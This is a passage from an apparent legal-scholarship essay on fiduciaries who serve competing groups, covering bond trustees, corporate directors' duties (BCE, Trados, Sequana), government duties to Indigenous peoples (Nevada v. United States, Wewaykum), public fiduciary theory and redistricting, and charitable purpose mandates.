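A New York case that he discusses, *Beck v. Manufacturers Hanover Trust* (1995), illustrates the first limit. Mexico had bought more than 95 per cent of a railway company's defaulted bonds because it wanted the property that secured them. It called for an auction at which nobody else was going to bid. The trustee set a very low minimum price without getting a fair outside valuation. A bondholder would normally want a high price, but Mexico wanted a low one because it was also the buyer. The court held that the bondholders needed a disinterested valuation.

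A separate trustee for each class would remove the trustee's divided duty. American law partly requires this for public bond issues, where a trustee who acts for classes of different rank must resign the conflicting posts within 90 days of a default. But the first trustee often has to make critical decisions before a successor takes over. Schwarcz also fears that separate trustees would have little incentive to cooperate, which could worsen the conflict between investors.

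Some vehicles divided the assets instead. Seward & Kissel's *When In Doubt Vertical Slice It* describes how Whistlejacket and several Citigroup vehicles gave their most junior investors a share of the assets in exchange for their notes. Those investors, who often also paid some cash, could then wait for a better price without making the senior investors wait. This is probably the cleanest solution if the parties can agree on the size of the share.

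The trustee can also go to court, as Orion's did. Schwarcz found that English courts had decided such cases within about six months, and sometimes within days. New York cases took more than eighteen months unless the parties dropped them early. In England, the receivers of Sigma Finance applied on 3 November 2008 and had a judgment on 7 November, though one of the judges who heard the appeal said he would have liked more time to work out his reasons. A court may also return the decision to the trustee, as in *Bank of New York*.

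Schwarcz therefore wants to protect trustees with a version of the business judgment rule. Under that rule, courts presume that company directors were properly informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. He argues that trustees would then take sensible risks instead of foreclosing to protect themselves or waiting for a lawyer's approval.

His cost-benefit argument for this is rather weak. He counts the benefits as sufficiently certain, but leaves out the main costs, such as less careful trustees, because they are uncertain. He acknowledges that some readers will object. The omission matters because his rule relies heavily on trustees predicting prices, and the business judgment rule would make a careless prediction harder to challenge.

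### A duty to the company

Schwarcz compares his rule for junior investors with company law. While a company can pay its debts, its directors may concentrate on the shareholders, who are paid after the creditors, just as junior investors are paid after senior ones. But directors owe a single duty to the company, which the law treats as a person distinct from its shareholders, lenders and employees. They do not have to balance separate duties to each group.

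The Supreme Court of Canada's *BCE Inc. v. 1976 Debentureholders* (2008) concerned a C$52 billion plan to buy BCE, which owned the telephone company Bell Canada. A group led by the Ontario teachers' pension plan offered C$42.75 a share, about 40 per cent above the market price. The buyers would put in nearly C$8 billion of new equity, and Bell Canada would guarantee about C$30 billion of BCE's debt. Investors already held C$7.2 billion of Bell Canada's debentures, a type of long-term bond. The extra debt made default more likely, and the debentures lost about 20 per cent of their value on average, or roughly C$1.4 billion in total.

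The shareholders approved the plan with 97.93 per cent of the vote. The debentureholders, mostly large financial institutions, went to court. Quebec's Court of Appeal held that the directors should have considered whether they could restructure the deal to protect the debentures while still giving the shareholders a satisfactory price.

The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the directors owed their duty to the company and that, when its stakeholders' interests conflicted, there was "no principle that one set of interests should prevail over another". The directors had to treat each affected group fairly, and the Court found they had done so by considering the debentureholders' interests and undertaking to honour their contracts. All three competing bids would have greatly increased Bell Canada's debt, and the debentureholders could have negotiated protection against that when they lent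 the money.

The law firm Osler concluded in *Key Lessons from the BCE Decision* (2008) that Canadian directors need not maximise value for shareholders when control of the company changes hands. Directors may consider employees, suppliers, creditors and the environment, but need not do so.

The debentureholders' fears had some basis. The buyout collapsed in December 2008 after the accounting firm KPMG would not certify that BCE would be solvent with so much debt.

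Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, defines directors' duties more narrowly. *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (Laster, 2013) held that directors must try to maximise the company's value for its residual claimants, who receive whatever remains after fixed claims are paid. At Trados, a translation-software company, these were the common stockholders. Venture capital firms held preferred stock that entitled them to the first $57.9 million from any sale. In 2005 the board sold the company for $60 million.

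That would have left $2.1 million for the common stockholders, but the board had promised managers a bonus for selling the company. The managers received $7.8 million, the preferred stockholders $52.2 million and the common stockholders nothing. The bonus plan cost the preferred stockholders about a tenth of their entitlement and the common stockholders the entire $2.1 million.

Most of the directors were not disinterested and independent, so the board had to prove that the sale was entirely fair. Laster found that it had not followed a fair process and that some of the testimony was less than credible. The directors still won because he concluded that the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale. The court accepted an expert's valuation of $51.9 million, according to Potter Anderson's *In re Trados S'holder Litig*, which was less than the $57.9 million preference. The preferred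 stock also earned an 8 per cent cumulative dividend, so the amount owed ahead of the common stock kept growing, and Trados had no realistic chance of growing fast enough to overtake it.

*Loyal to Whom* (Richards, Layton & Finger, 2010) explains that earlier Delaware cases had allowed directors to favor common stockholders over preferred stockholders when their interests conflicted. But the common stockholders in *Trados*, like the juniors with only $4 million at stake, had very little to lose from a gamble. The decision shows that directors who owe a duty to residual claimants do not always have to keep a company going in the hope of a return for them.

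In *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA* (2022), the UK Supreme Court considered how directors' duties change as a company approaches insolvency. In May 2009 the directors of a British company, AWA, paid a dividend of €135 million to its parent, Sequana. AWA was solvent, but it was liable for part of the cost of cleaning up a polluted river in Wisconsin, and nobody knew how large the bill would be. AWA went into insolvent administration almost ten years later. BTI, which had taken over AWA's legal claims, sued the directors for failing to consider the creditors' interests.

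The court held that directors owe their duty to the company throughout, but that near insolvency the company's interests include those of its creditors as a whole. The majority held that this happens when the directors know or ought to know that the company is insolvent or close to it, or that an insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. The directors must then weigh the creditors' interests against the shareholders', and give the creditors' interests more weight as the company's position worsens. If an insolvent liquidation or administration becomes inevitable, the creditors' interests come first. The claim against AWA's directors failed because in 2009 there was a real risk that the company would become insolvent one day, but it was not probable.

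This sliding scale deals with shareholders' incentive to gamble better than a rule that always favours whoever is paid last. If a company with $80 million of debt has assets worth $100 million, its shareholders have $20 million of their own at risk. If the assets fall to $84 million, the shareholders have only $4 million left to lose, and the creditors' interests count for more. However, creditors remain exposed when insolvency is a serious risk but not yet probable. They must then rely on their contracts and on other laws. BTI, for example, won a separate claim against Sequana under a statute that protects creditors from transactions meant to put assets beyond their reach.

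### Who decides what is good for the company

A single duty to the company has practical advantages. Directors do not have to breach one duty to perform another, and a disappointed lender cannot claim that they owed a duty to him. H2O's *NACEPF v. Gheewalla*, a casebook note on a 2007 Delaware decision, distinguishes who may sue from whose interests the duty protects. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed creditors of an insolvent company to sue directors on the company's behalf, but not for breach of a duty owed to the creditors themselves. Anything they recover goes to the company, so the first creditor to sue cannot take it all.

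Ontario Condo Law's *The Supreme Court on Directors' Fiduciary Duty* (2009) applies *BCE* to condominium boards. If the roof leaks, an owner who plans to sell next month may want to keep fees low, while one who is staying wants a new roof. Directors who ask what is good for the building's corporation will probably repair the roof.

Similarly, a trustee required to maximise the total value of the collateral would know what to do in every case in the table. With $84 million of collateral and even odds, however, the juniors' chance of a gain would come at the seniors' expense.

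A duty owed to the company gives directors much less guidance when the dispute is about who should gain and who should lose. A company has no well-being apart from that of the people with a stake in it. In *BCE* the directors had to weigh a large gain for shareholders against a loss for lenders, and they could not do this by relying on the phrase "best interests of the company" alone. The Canadian court left the choice to them, provided they acted fairly. Delaware law identifies the company's interests largely with those of the residual claimants, and English law includes creditors' interests as insolvency approaches. The duty is owed to the company in all three places, but each approach is a substantive choice about whose interests count.

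An old objection to leaving the choice to directors is that a manager told to serve two masters is "answerable to neither", as Easterbrook and Fischel argued in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991). He can say that he closed a factory because the shareholders needed the savings, or kept it open because the workers needed their jobs, when he was really protecting his own position, and a court would struggle to tell. A manager who has to maximise the value of the shares can at least be judged by one measure. Fisch and Schwartz use much the same argument to insist that a pension fund's managers need a single principal.

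Blair and Stout argued in *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (1999) that a public company depends on people who make investments they cannot easily take elsewhere. An engineer might spend ten years learning a system that only her employer uses. The shareholders could then hold down her pay, because those skills are worth little to anyone else, or she could threaten to leave at a critical moment unless they paid her more. No contract can cover every such possibility, and if each side expects the other to take advantage, neither will invest enough.

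Blair and Stout's solution is a board that none of these groups controls. The engineer, the lenders and the shareholders all give up some power to directors, who decide how to divide what the groups produce together. On this view, the arrangement is valuable because the directors are independent of any one group. Rules against self-dealing stop directors from taking the gains for themselves, and the business judgment rule stops each group from going to court whenever it dislikes its share.

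Blair and Stout's argument explains why people might sensibly agree to a board that considers several groups. It is less convincing as a description of how directors behave, because shareholders elect them and many directors own shares. *Trados* is not a fair test of the argument, because Blair and Stout were writing about public companies and the case involved a private company whose investors appointed several of its directors.

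Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita provided better evidence in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021). They studied more than 100 sales of public companies to private equity firms in American states whose laws let directors consider employees, creditors and other groups. The directors and executives negotiated gains for shareholders and themselves, but very little protection for anyone else. The laws evidently did not make these boards neutral mediators.

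Easterbrook and Fischel's objection is therefore strongest where directors have wide discretion and only one group can remove them. The groups without votes have some protection, since a lender can demand stricter terms next time and an engineer can look for another job. Citizens usually cannot leave as easily, which is a problem for theorists who model government on company law.

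## The state as fiduciary for groups that disagree, 1983 to 2016

The federal government had to claim water in court from the Truckee River for both the Pyramid Lake Paiute Tribe in Nevada and a farming scheme called the Newlands Project. The tribe did not choose its representative. The government had set aside the tribe's reservation in 1859, and it includes Pyramid Lake and the last stretch of the Truckee, which feeds the lake. In 1902 Congress told the department that supervised the tribes to also irrigate dry land in the West. The department planned the Newlands Project, which would take water out of the river before it reached the reservation.

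### A tribe and an irrigation project

In 1913 the government sued everyone who used the river in Nevada, so that a court could settle all the rights at once. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Nevada v. United States* (1983), the government claimed 500 cubic feet of water a second for the reservation. In 1924 a court-appointed official proposed 58.7 cubic feet a second for the reservation, to irrigate 3,130 acres, and 1,500 for the project, to irrigate up to 232,800 acres. A settlement signed in 1935 added water for another 2,745 acres of the reservation, because the government insisted on it. When a judge made the settlement final in 1944, the government had not pressed a claim for water to keep the fish alive.

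In 1973 the federal government sued again, this time for enough water to preserve the lake and its fishery. The defendants, who included about 3,800 project farmers, replied that the 1944 judgment had settled the matter permanently. A federal appeals court held that the judgment did not settle the dispute between the tribe and the farmers. The same government lawyers had represented both, and the court found that the government had compromised its duty of undivided loyalty to the tribe.

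The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Rehnquist accepted that a private fiduciary breaches his duty just by representing conflicting interests without his beneficiary's consent. But Congress had required the government "to carry water on at least two shoulders", he said, so the government could not follow "the fastidious standards of a private fiduciary". Those standards would prevent it from representing a tribe whenever Congress had also told it to represent someone else. He added that private trust law might describe the government's duty fairly well where only the government and a tribe were involved.

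On this reasoning, Congress is like the mother, whose trustee may serve both her husband and her children because she gave him that job. But the trustee must still be impartial. The Supreme Court did not ask whether the government had been impartial, and it expressly declined to judge how well it had represented the tribe.

The evidence on that point was mixed. The trial judge had found that senior officials resolved the conflict through "political and policy decisions" that gave up any right to water for the fishery. The Supreme Court thought this finding reflected the nature of a democratic government with more than one responsibility. It also suggested that the Bureau of Indian Affairs, the agency responsible for the tribes, may have made the decision alone. In 1926 the head of the bureau had written that the Paiutes should look forward, at least in part, to "a different means of livelihood"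 from fishing and hunting.

The Court was more willing to use ideas from trust law on the farmers' behalf. The government argued that it owned both allocations and could therefore move water from the project to the reservation. Rehnquist replied that the water rights were not "like so many bushels of wheat", and that the government owned them in name only while the benefit belonged to the farmers. The farmers kept the water, and any remedy the tribe had was against the government. The tribe had already used that remedy, bringing a claim in 1951 and settling it for $8 million.

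The farmers' reliance on the 1944 judgment could have justified much of this result without any change to the duty of loyalty. Private law often lets an innocent buyer keep trust property and leaves the beneficiary to sue the trustee. Justice Brennan's concurring opinion comes close to this view. He joined the Court's opinion on the understanding that the tribe had a remedy for the government's admitted breach of duty. He also wrote that when the law takes people's rights for the benefit of others, it should compensate them.

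### Two bands and two reserves

In *Wewaykum Indian Band v. Canada* (2002), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the same kind of claim by two groups against the same fiduciary. The groups, the Wewaykum and the Wewaikai, are bands of the Laich-kwil-tach First Nation in British Columbia. According to a summary of the case by RAVEN, a Canadian charity, the federal government assigned two reserves to the Wewaikai in 1902, and the Wewaikai gave up one of them to the Wewaykum in 1907. The official who recorded the transfer put a ditto mark beside the other reserve, which made it look as if the Wewaykum had both.

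Each band later claimed both reserves, arguing that it would have had them if the Crown (here, the federal government) had done its duty. The Crown could not have satisfied one band without dispossessing the other. The Court held that the Crown had to be even-handed between them, and dismissed both claims. The Crown had met the obligations it owed when it created the reserves, and the bands had also sued too late, according to the Centre for First Nations Governance's *Weywaykum Indian Band v. Canada*.

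In *Wewaykum*, the bands' own conduct counted against them. A 2003 Alberta judgment, reproduced in Alexi's *What is the test for a claim of breach of fiduciary duty*, contrasts its facts with those of *Wewaykum*. It describes the Wewaikai's forebears as informed and autonomous people who had settled a difference with a sister band in good faith, and says it would be patronising to claim that they did not know what they were doing. The Paiutes had made no such agreement with the farmers, because others settled on their behalf.

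Canadian courts relax the private standard to varying degrees. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness before a parliamentary committee described the Crown's duty as a spectrum. Before a reserve exists, the Crown must balance a First Nation's interests against those of other people. Once the reserve exists, and particularly when the Crown disposes of reserve land, the duty is closer to a private fiduciary's, though some balancing may remain. In a later case, the Supreme Court of Canada found that the government had no duty to invest oil and gas royalties it held for two First Nations. Mondaq's *Supreme Court of Canada Clarifies Crown's Fiduciary Obligation* reports that the judges read the duty in light of the relevant statutes and the Crown's responsibilities to all Canadians.

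The two countries therefore agree more than the facts of the cases suggest. In both, a government may serve rival groups because the legislature has told it to, but its duty is stricter when it controls something that already belongs to one group. Similarly, the pension trustees in *Edge* had more freedom over the surplus than those in Oregon had over members' existing accounts.

### Agencies and the people a statute protects

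The governments in these cases had accepted special duties to Indigenous peoples. Public fiduciary theory extends the idea to everyone who lives under a government's power. In *Fiduciary Foundations of Administrative Law* (2006), the American legal scholar Evan Criddle applied it to regulators. He argued that Congress and the president act together like settlors on the people's behalf, entrusting an agency with discretion over some area of public concern while keeping some control over it. The agency owes duties of care and loyalty to its statutory beneficiaries, the people the law is meant to serve.

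Criddle conceded that judges rarely use the word "fiduciary" about agencies, but he argued that they enforce similar duties under other names, for example when they strike down a decision as "arbitrary and capricious". An agency must act prudently, impartially and without undue self-interest. It must hear from interest groups when it makes rules, but it need not do what they want.

Suppose a statute requires an agency to limit smoke from power stations to protect health. People with asthma want a low limit, and coal miners want a high one. On Criddle's model the agency can start from the statute, much as a trustee starts from the will, and the statute favours the people with asthma. The miners' jobs count only as far as Congress made them relevant. This is an advantage over asking what is good for the public in general. But many statutes require an agency to weigh costs against benefits,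 or simply to serve the public interest. The miners are then beneficiaries too, and the statute does not rank the two groups.

Criddle also proposed two changes that would help people who lose under such a statute. Courts would let more beneficiaries sue when an agency's decision prevents them from defending their rights through the democratic process, provided they can adequately represent others in the same position. Courts would also review agencies more strictly where the president has little control over them.

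### Acting in everyone's name

Evan Fox-Decent, a Canadian legal theorist, extended the argument from agencies to the state itself in *Sovereignty's Promise* (2011), and he and Criddle applied it to international law in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016). They base the state's duty on its power over people rather than on their consent. A citizen cannot pass a law, run a court or punish a thief on her own authority. The state holds these powers over her whether or not she agreed to it, roughly as a guardian holds power over a child. Criddle and Fox-Decent argue that such power is legitimate only if the state neither dominates the people subject to it nor uses them as mere instruments, so it must exercise its powers on their behalf.

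This avoids an old difficulty for social contract theories, which is that people never actually agreed to the contract. It also gives the state the same problem as the mother's trustee, on a much larger scale. A duty of loyalty usually means acting in what the fiduciary believes to be the beneficiary's best interests. Criddle, Fox-Decent and colleagues acknowledge in the introduction to a later collection, *Fiduciary Government*, that nobody can do this for each of several million people, and that it is very hard to say what their best interests are in aggregate.

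Criddle and Fox-Decent answer that loyalty to many people becomes a duty of fairness and reasonableness towards them. In *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory* (2016), they quote their own book's requirement that every state action be "interpretable as action taken in the name of or on behalf of" everyone subject to the state's power. The word "interpretable" makes this much weaker than a duty to benefit everyone. The state needs a justification that it could offer to the people who lose as well as to those who win, but it need not make each person better off or get each person's agreement.

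Suppose a government can afford either flood defences for a town of 20,000 people or a hospital for a region of 200,000, and chooses the hospital because it expects to save more lives. The townspeople may think this a mistake, but the government can give them its reason without treating them as if they did not matter. If it chose the hospital because the town votes for the opposition, it would have no such reason to give them. The test rules out that second decision, but it would also have allowed the government to build the flood defences because the town faces the more urgent danger. Like English pension law, a duty of fairness and reasonableness excludes some grounds for a decision and leaves a wide choice among the rest.

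Critics objected that a trustee shows partiality to the beneficiaries of the trust, whereas an official has to balance everyone's interests. For related reasons, Timothy Endicott thinks that ordinary public administration differs in kind from trusteeship. Criddle and Fox-Decent replied in *Fiduciary Government* that private fiduciaries often have two commissions. A lawyer owes a first-order duty to her client and a second-order duty to the public, which limits what she may do for the client. Similarly, a legislator owes a first-order duty to her constituents and a second-order one to the whole nation. According to the book's introduction, fiduciaries in such relationships owe "fair and reasonable regard" instead of undivided loyalty.

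The comparison works well where the second duty is a definite rule. A lawyer may not lie to the court, however much it would help her client, and she can apply this rule without weighing anything. The comparison is less useful where the second duty is to serve other people's interests. In *Nevada* the government was acting for both the tribe and the farmers, and calling one duty first-order and the other second-order would not have settled how much water each should get.

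### Assemblywoman X

Company lawyers have argued for decades about whom directors serve. Leib, Ponet and Serota (2013), in *Mapping Public Fiduciary Relationships*, complain that theorists of the state have neglected the same question. They show why it matters in *Translating Fiduciary Principles Into Public Law* (2013), a reply to another scholar, using the example of Assemblywoman X, who represents District 77 in the 150-member New York State Assembly. Only District 77 elects her, but she votes on the criminal law and the budget of the whole state. Her oath is to the constitutions of New York and the United States and does not mention her constituents. If she drew electoral boundaries in a closely divided state, she could affect who became president.

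Leib, Ponet and Serota conclude that the representative of District 77 is probably a fiduciary for both her district and the people of New York, and occasionally for the whole nation. If these duties conflict, they think the state should come before the district. How she should follow that ranking depends partly on what kind of fiduciary she is. An agent would normally carry out her principals' wishes, while a trustee would use her own judgment about their interests. A proposal to close a hospital in District 77 and build a better one elsewhere could divide her constituents from the rest of the state. If she were an agent, she would also have to decide whose instructions to follow.

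Theodore Rave, the scholar they were answering, had a narrower concern. In *Politicians as Fiduciaries* (2013), he argued that legislators breach a duty of loyalty when they manipulate election law to protect themselves. He wanted courts to be as suspicious of redistricting, the redrawing of electoral boundaries, as they are of deals that benefit a company's directors. Courts would closely examine plans drawn by sitting legislators and strike down disloyal ones. A legislature could avoid this scrutiny by giving up control of redistricting.

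Leib, Ponet and Serota object that Rave assumes the voters of District 77 are the only beneficiaries. If Assemblywoman X must ultimately serve the whole state, and she honestly believes that a plan is good for it, they find it hard to accuse her of self-dealing. This objection is not convincing, because a trustee who buys the family house from the trust is in breach whether the family has two members or ten, and her good faith is no defence. The people of the district, the state and the nation may want different boundaries, but none of these groups has much reason to want Assemblywoman X to choose her voters for her own benefit. Rave's complaint concerns the duty of loyalty, so it does not depend on how she should rank her beneficiaries, which is a question of impartiality.

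Two of their other objections are better. One is that both constitutions authorise legislators to draw districts, so the conflict is part of the job. The English judges in *Edge* reasoned similarly about the trustees who gained from their own decision. But those trustees still had to use their power for its proper purpose, and the authority to draw districts does not obviously allow legislators to draw them in order to stay in office.

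Leib, Ponet and Serota also point out that company law accepts a conflicted deal if a majority of disinterested directors approve it after full disclosure. The other 149 members have no direct stake in District 77, and in most states the governor can veto the plan. But each member has her own district, and members can trade support for one another's safe seats. Leib, Ponet and Serota also say that very few legislators are meaningfully independent, because political parties pressure them. If so, approval by the other members does little to remove the conflict.

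To see what Rave's rule would and would not catch, suppose that 500 voters live in five districts of 100, and that 300 support Party A and 200 support Party B.

| Where B's 200 supporters live | Seats for A | Seats for B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 in each of three districts, 10 in each of the others | 2 | 3 |
| 10 in each of three districts, 85 in each of the others | 3 | 2 |
| 40 in every district | 5 | 0 |

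Legislators from Party B might draw the first map to keep a majority they would not otherwise win. Members of both parties might agree on the second, which matches seats to votes exactly but ensures that none of them faces a serious contest. Rave could call either map disloyal. An official with no stake in the result might draw the third map by spreading each party's voters evenly, which would leave B's supporters, two-fifths of the electorate, with no representative from their party. They would have a complaint even though nobody had put self-interest first.

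Rave later drew this distinction himself. According to Criddle and colleagues, his chapter in *Fiduciary Government* separates agents who betray the people they serve from majorities who exploit minorities. Rules against self-interest deal with the first problem but do much less about the second, because voters and shareholders may ordinarily vote for their own advantage, provided they do not exploit the minority.

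The dispute was also about whether judges should be the ones to intervene. Leib, Ponet and Serota fear that judges would be partisan or appear so, and that close supervision would weaken other checks such as elections, newspapers and watchdog groups. They add that most legislatures would not give up control of the maps, so Rave's plan would often require judges to decide whether a map was fair, a task he thought they did badly. But elections are a poor check on legislators who have drawn themselves safe districts. An independent commission seems the better remedy, since a court can then ask who drew the map before it has to ask whether the map is fair. The US Supreme Court held in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019) that federal courts cannot decide claims of partisan gerrymandering, which ruled out most of what Rave had proposed for those courts.

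### Do the state's motives matter?

If a losing group can demand a justification, it matters whether the stated reason has to be the real one. Leib and Galoob, in *Fiduciary Political Theory* (2016), argue that fiduciary duties govern how a person thinks as well as what she does. A fiduciary must deliberate about her beneficiary's interests, do so for the right reasons, and keep looking for new information that might change her mind. They think judges have such duties but leave open whether agencies do. They mainly criticize Criddle and Fox-Decent's account of international law, because they think international law governs only how states behave.

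Leib and Galoob give the example of a surgeon who has badly botched every previous attempt at an operation. A patient who does not know this asks her to perform it, and by luck she guesses the right tendon and cuts it correctly. They say she would have breached a fiduciary duty even if the patient came to no harm, because she was careless with him. They also describe a fiduciary who looks after his beneficiary only because the two share a demanding religion, so his loyalty is to the faith even if he does everything the beneficiary needs.

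Leib and Galoob then imagine that State A refuses to send people to State B because it wants to please State B's enemy, State C. State A does not know that State B tortures prisoners, so its policy protects people from torture by accident. They say that this policy plainly complies with the UN Convention Against Torture. But a fiduciary who protected her beneficiaries only to please someone else would have failed them, so Leib and Galoob conclude that human rights law cannot be fiduciary law.

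Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that this describes friendship better than it describes law. A trustee can break the rules against self-dealing with the best of motives. If she takes proper care of her beneficiary, it does not matter legally whether she acts from religious solidarity, fear of a lawsuit or hope of heaven. Courts can make people do their duty, though not out of love, and can require officials to give reasons in public and let an independent body test them.

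They also dispute the torture example. A state breaches the convention by sending someone away when there are substantial grounds to expect torture. State A had no such grounds, so its motive for keeping people was irrelevant. In *Agiza v. Sweden* (2005), the UN Committee Against Torture treated the time of removal as decisive, so a state can be in breach even if the person it deports is never tortured. How a state reached its decision therefore does matter in international law, but only its public reasons count, not its private motives.

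Criddle and Fox-Decent make the stronger argument about international law, but they go too far in calling a fiduciary's motives irrelevant. In both *Withers* and *Blankenship*, the judges asked whom the pension trustees had been trying to help, and the answer helped to decide each case. Even if these courts were examining the trustees' purposes and not their deeper motives, a trustee whose stated purpose was a pretence would still lose.

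Leib and Galoob's standard is also very hard to apply to a legislature. If 80 members vote for a dam, 30 may do so to help farmers, 30 to get a campaign donation and 20 without reading the bill. The legislature then has no single reason for acting. A court can still ask whether the dam serves a proper purpose and whether anyone considered the people downstream. This is a practical argument for relying on public reasons, but pretexts remain a risk. A government with millions of beneficiaries can nearly always name some who gain from a decision and cite their gain as a respectable public reason.

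### What a losing group can demand

Sometimes a losing group can insist on a particular result. Criddle and Fox-Decent treat the bans on torture, genocide, apartheid and arbitrary killing like private law's strict rules against self-dealing. A state cannot justify these acts by showing that it thought carefully about its victims or that most people benefited. Laura Underkuffler, in *Fiduciary Government*, argues that citizens can also claim welfare, education and health care, partly because the state creates and enforces the property rules that leave some people in desperate need. Many other theorists have been reluctant to go that far, and her argument leaves open how much each group should get when the budget cannot cover everyone.

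More often, the state may limit a right if it can justify the limit. Under most human rights treaties, a court first asks whether the state has interfered with the right. If so, the state must show that it took appropriate steps to reduce the harm and that the interference was a proportionate way to achieve a public aim. International courts leave governments some room for judgment, known as the margin of appreciation, and do not usually ask whether the policy was the best one. But they reject a justification that rests on an improper purpose or an irrelevant consideration.

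This test gives a losing group more than a right to hear reasons. If the government had faced it over the Truckee, it would have had to explain why irrigating the desert required so much of the water that the lake needed. Justice Brennan listed several ways to help the fishery without breaking the 1944 judgment, including better irrigation works, better dam management and the use of unclaimed floodwater. If leaky canals were wasting water, the tribe could have demanded that the government repair them before letting the lake shrink, but not that it abandon the farms.

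A group can also ask for a fair hearing, but courts differ about what that includes. The Paiutes argued that they had received neither proper notice of the original lawsuit nor a chance to speak. The U.S. Supreme Court held that they had received both through the government, which represented them. In *Suresh v. Canada* (2002), by contrast, Canada wanted to deport a man who said he would face torture. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the government had to disclose its case to him so that he could answer it himself.

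The American answer is hard to reconcile with a fair hearing, because the Paiutes' representative was also claiming water for their rivals. In *Gilmore*, a dispute about one family's bonds, the court appointed a separate guardian for the great-grandchildren. A separate lawyer for the tribe would not have stopped Congress from building the Newlands Project, but would at least have claimed water for the fish in 1913, when the court could still have divided the river differently.

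None of these demands protects a group well against losing every time. A government might put a prison, a landfill and a motorway in the same district over thirty years and give a sensible reason for each. The pensioners who never received a share of the surplus would have the same complaint. A duty of fairness could address that complaint only if courts looked at the whole series of decisions, but the judges in these cases mostly reviewed one decision at a time. Compensation can help, as Brennan thought, but the tribe received its $8 million partly in exchange for giving up any further claim against the government.

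### People outside the state

Under public fiduciary theory, a state owes duties to everyone subject to its power, including many non-citizens. A tourist must obey the criminal law, and the man in *Suresh* was subject to Canada's power although he had no vote there. On this theory, the government must be able to justify its treatment of him to the man himself as well as to the Canadians who wanted him removed. Criddle and Fox-Decent also apply the idea to armies that occupy foreign territory and to the international administrations that once ran Kosovo and East Timor, since these also govern people who did not choose them.

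The theory is harder to apply to people whom a state affects but does not govern. If a country dams a river for its own farmers, families across the border may lose their water without being subject to its laws. Criddle and Fox-Decent's second-order duty is meant to extend beyond the border. They describe states as fiduciaries of humanity and argue that states must cooperate to protect human rights everywhere. Eyal Benvenisti likewise treats sovereignty as a trusteeship for humanity. Some writers would also include future citizens among a legislator's beneficiaries.

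These duties give outsiders a claim to consideration, but probably not to equal treatment. A government that spent its health budget wherever in the world it would save the most lives would neglect its first-order duty to its own people. A government may therefore favor its own farmers to some extent, but Criddle and Fox-Decent's distinction does not settle how much. It is easier to defend a minimum standard, under which the upstream country should find out how the dam will affect the families below it, hear their objections, and not take their drinking water to grow a little more cotton.

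Governments have also used fiduciary language to justify ruling outsiders. Leib and Galoob note its prominent use to support colonialism and the seizure of property. Criddle and Fox-Decent's insistence on public reasons and independent review is partly an answer to this danger, since a colonial official could call himself a trustee without explaining his decisions to the people he ruled. Their answer depends on a court or other body that outsiders can reach and that the government will obey, which the families below the dam may not have.

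## Whether the public can be a beneficiary, 2014 to 2024

In the 1950s an English court struck down a council's plan to let pensioners travel free on its buses. It held that free travel was a gift to one section of the community at the expense of local taxpayers, whom the council had a duty to treat impartially. In *Public and Private Fiduciaries* (2024), Jackson uses the case to warn against applying private trust law to government.

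The result depended on whom or what the council served. If it served the taxpayers, the free travel was a cost to them. If it served everyone in the area, it was choosing between two groups of beneficiaries, as the pension trustees in *Edge* did when they divided the surplus, and a court might have let its choice stand. If it served a purpose, such as providing public transport, the court should have asked whether free travel helped to achieve it. Anyone who calls the state a fiduciary has to make a similar choice.

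### Serving a purpose

Miller and Gold (2015), in *Fiduciary Governance*, argue that many fiduciaries must pursue a stated purpose rather than serve particular people. They call these fiduciaries' mandates governance mandates, or purpose mandates. Lawyers, parents and the trustees of family trusts have service mandates instead, because each acts for someone a court can identify.

The clearest example is a charitable trust. Suppose the mother had left her £1 million to relieve poverty in her town instead of to her family. Unlike a private trust, a charitable trust does not need beneficiaries whom a court can identify, and it fails if the settlor meant it to benefit specific people. The trustee will help some of the town's poor, but none of them has a right to a payment. A family she turns away cannot sue her for a share, whereas under the family trust the husband could have sued her for withholding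 his income.

Someone else therefore has to hold the trustee to the purpose. In America this is usually the state's attorney general. A co-trustee or a person with a special interest may also sue, and many states now let the settlor do so. Miller and Gold call the trustee's duties "standalone", meaning that they bind her although she owes them to nobody in particular. She must avoid personal interests that could interfere with the purpose, and must not take on a second mandate that conflicts with it. If the purpose becomes impossible, as when a nineteenth-century trust for horses retired from pulling fire wagons has no horses left to care for in the twentieth, a court may redirect the money to a similar purpose.

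Governments also set up corporations for public purposes. Congress created the National Fish and Wildlife Foundation in 1984 by a statute that lists its purposes. Anglers may benefit from its work, but they have no right to any particular project, and if they dislike the purposes they must complain to Congress. Miller and Gold think even business directors have a purpose mandate if Blair and Stout are right that a board balances the interests of everyone who invests in the company.

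Miller and Gold believe that much of government works this way. If it does, theorists can avoid the difficult task of identifying beneficiaries. A judge cannot take the side of both litigants, so the litigants are unlikely to be her beneficiaries. "The people" is vague, since it could mean the residents of her district, all citizens, or foreigners whom her ruling affects. If her office exists to serve legality and justice, nobody has to choose among these groups. Miller and Gold make a similar argument about the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition. Criddle had described it as a fiduciary for the people its statute protects, but they reply that, on his own account, an agency mostly balances interests in pursuit of a purpose that Congress has set.

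Leib, Ponet and Serota had already rejected a similar view in *A Fiduciary Theory of Judging* (2013), Sarah Cravens's claim that judges are trustees of the common law. They answered that fiduciary duties belong to relationships of power and vulnerability, so a judge's beneficiaries must be the citizens who have entrusted her with power. This explains well why the duties exist, since a judge who takes bribes harms people. But charity law shows that a fiduciary can have a duty meant to help people without any of them having a personal right to enforce it.

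Other public fiduciary theorists could accept much of the argument. In *The Public Trust*, Endicott (2018) quotes Fox-Decent's *Sovereignty's Promise*, which describes the most fundamental fiduciary duty as "fidelity to the other-regarding purposes for which fiduciary power is held".

### Whether a purpose removes the conflict

A purpose settles some conflicts. If a resident wants the mother's charity to repair the golf club, the trustee can refuse because that would not relieve poverty. But she still has to choose between hot meals for pensioners and training for unemployed teenagers. Both relieve poverty, and she cannot afford everything. The conflict between the two groups becomes a dispute about what relieving poverty means or how best to do it.

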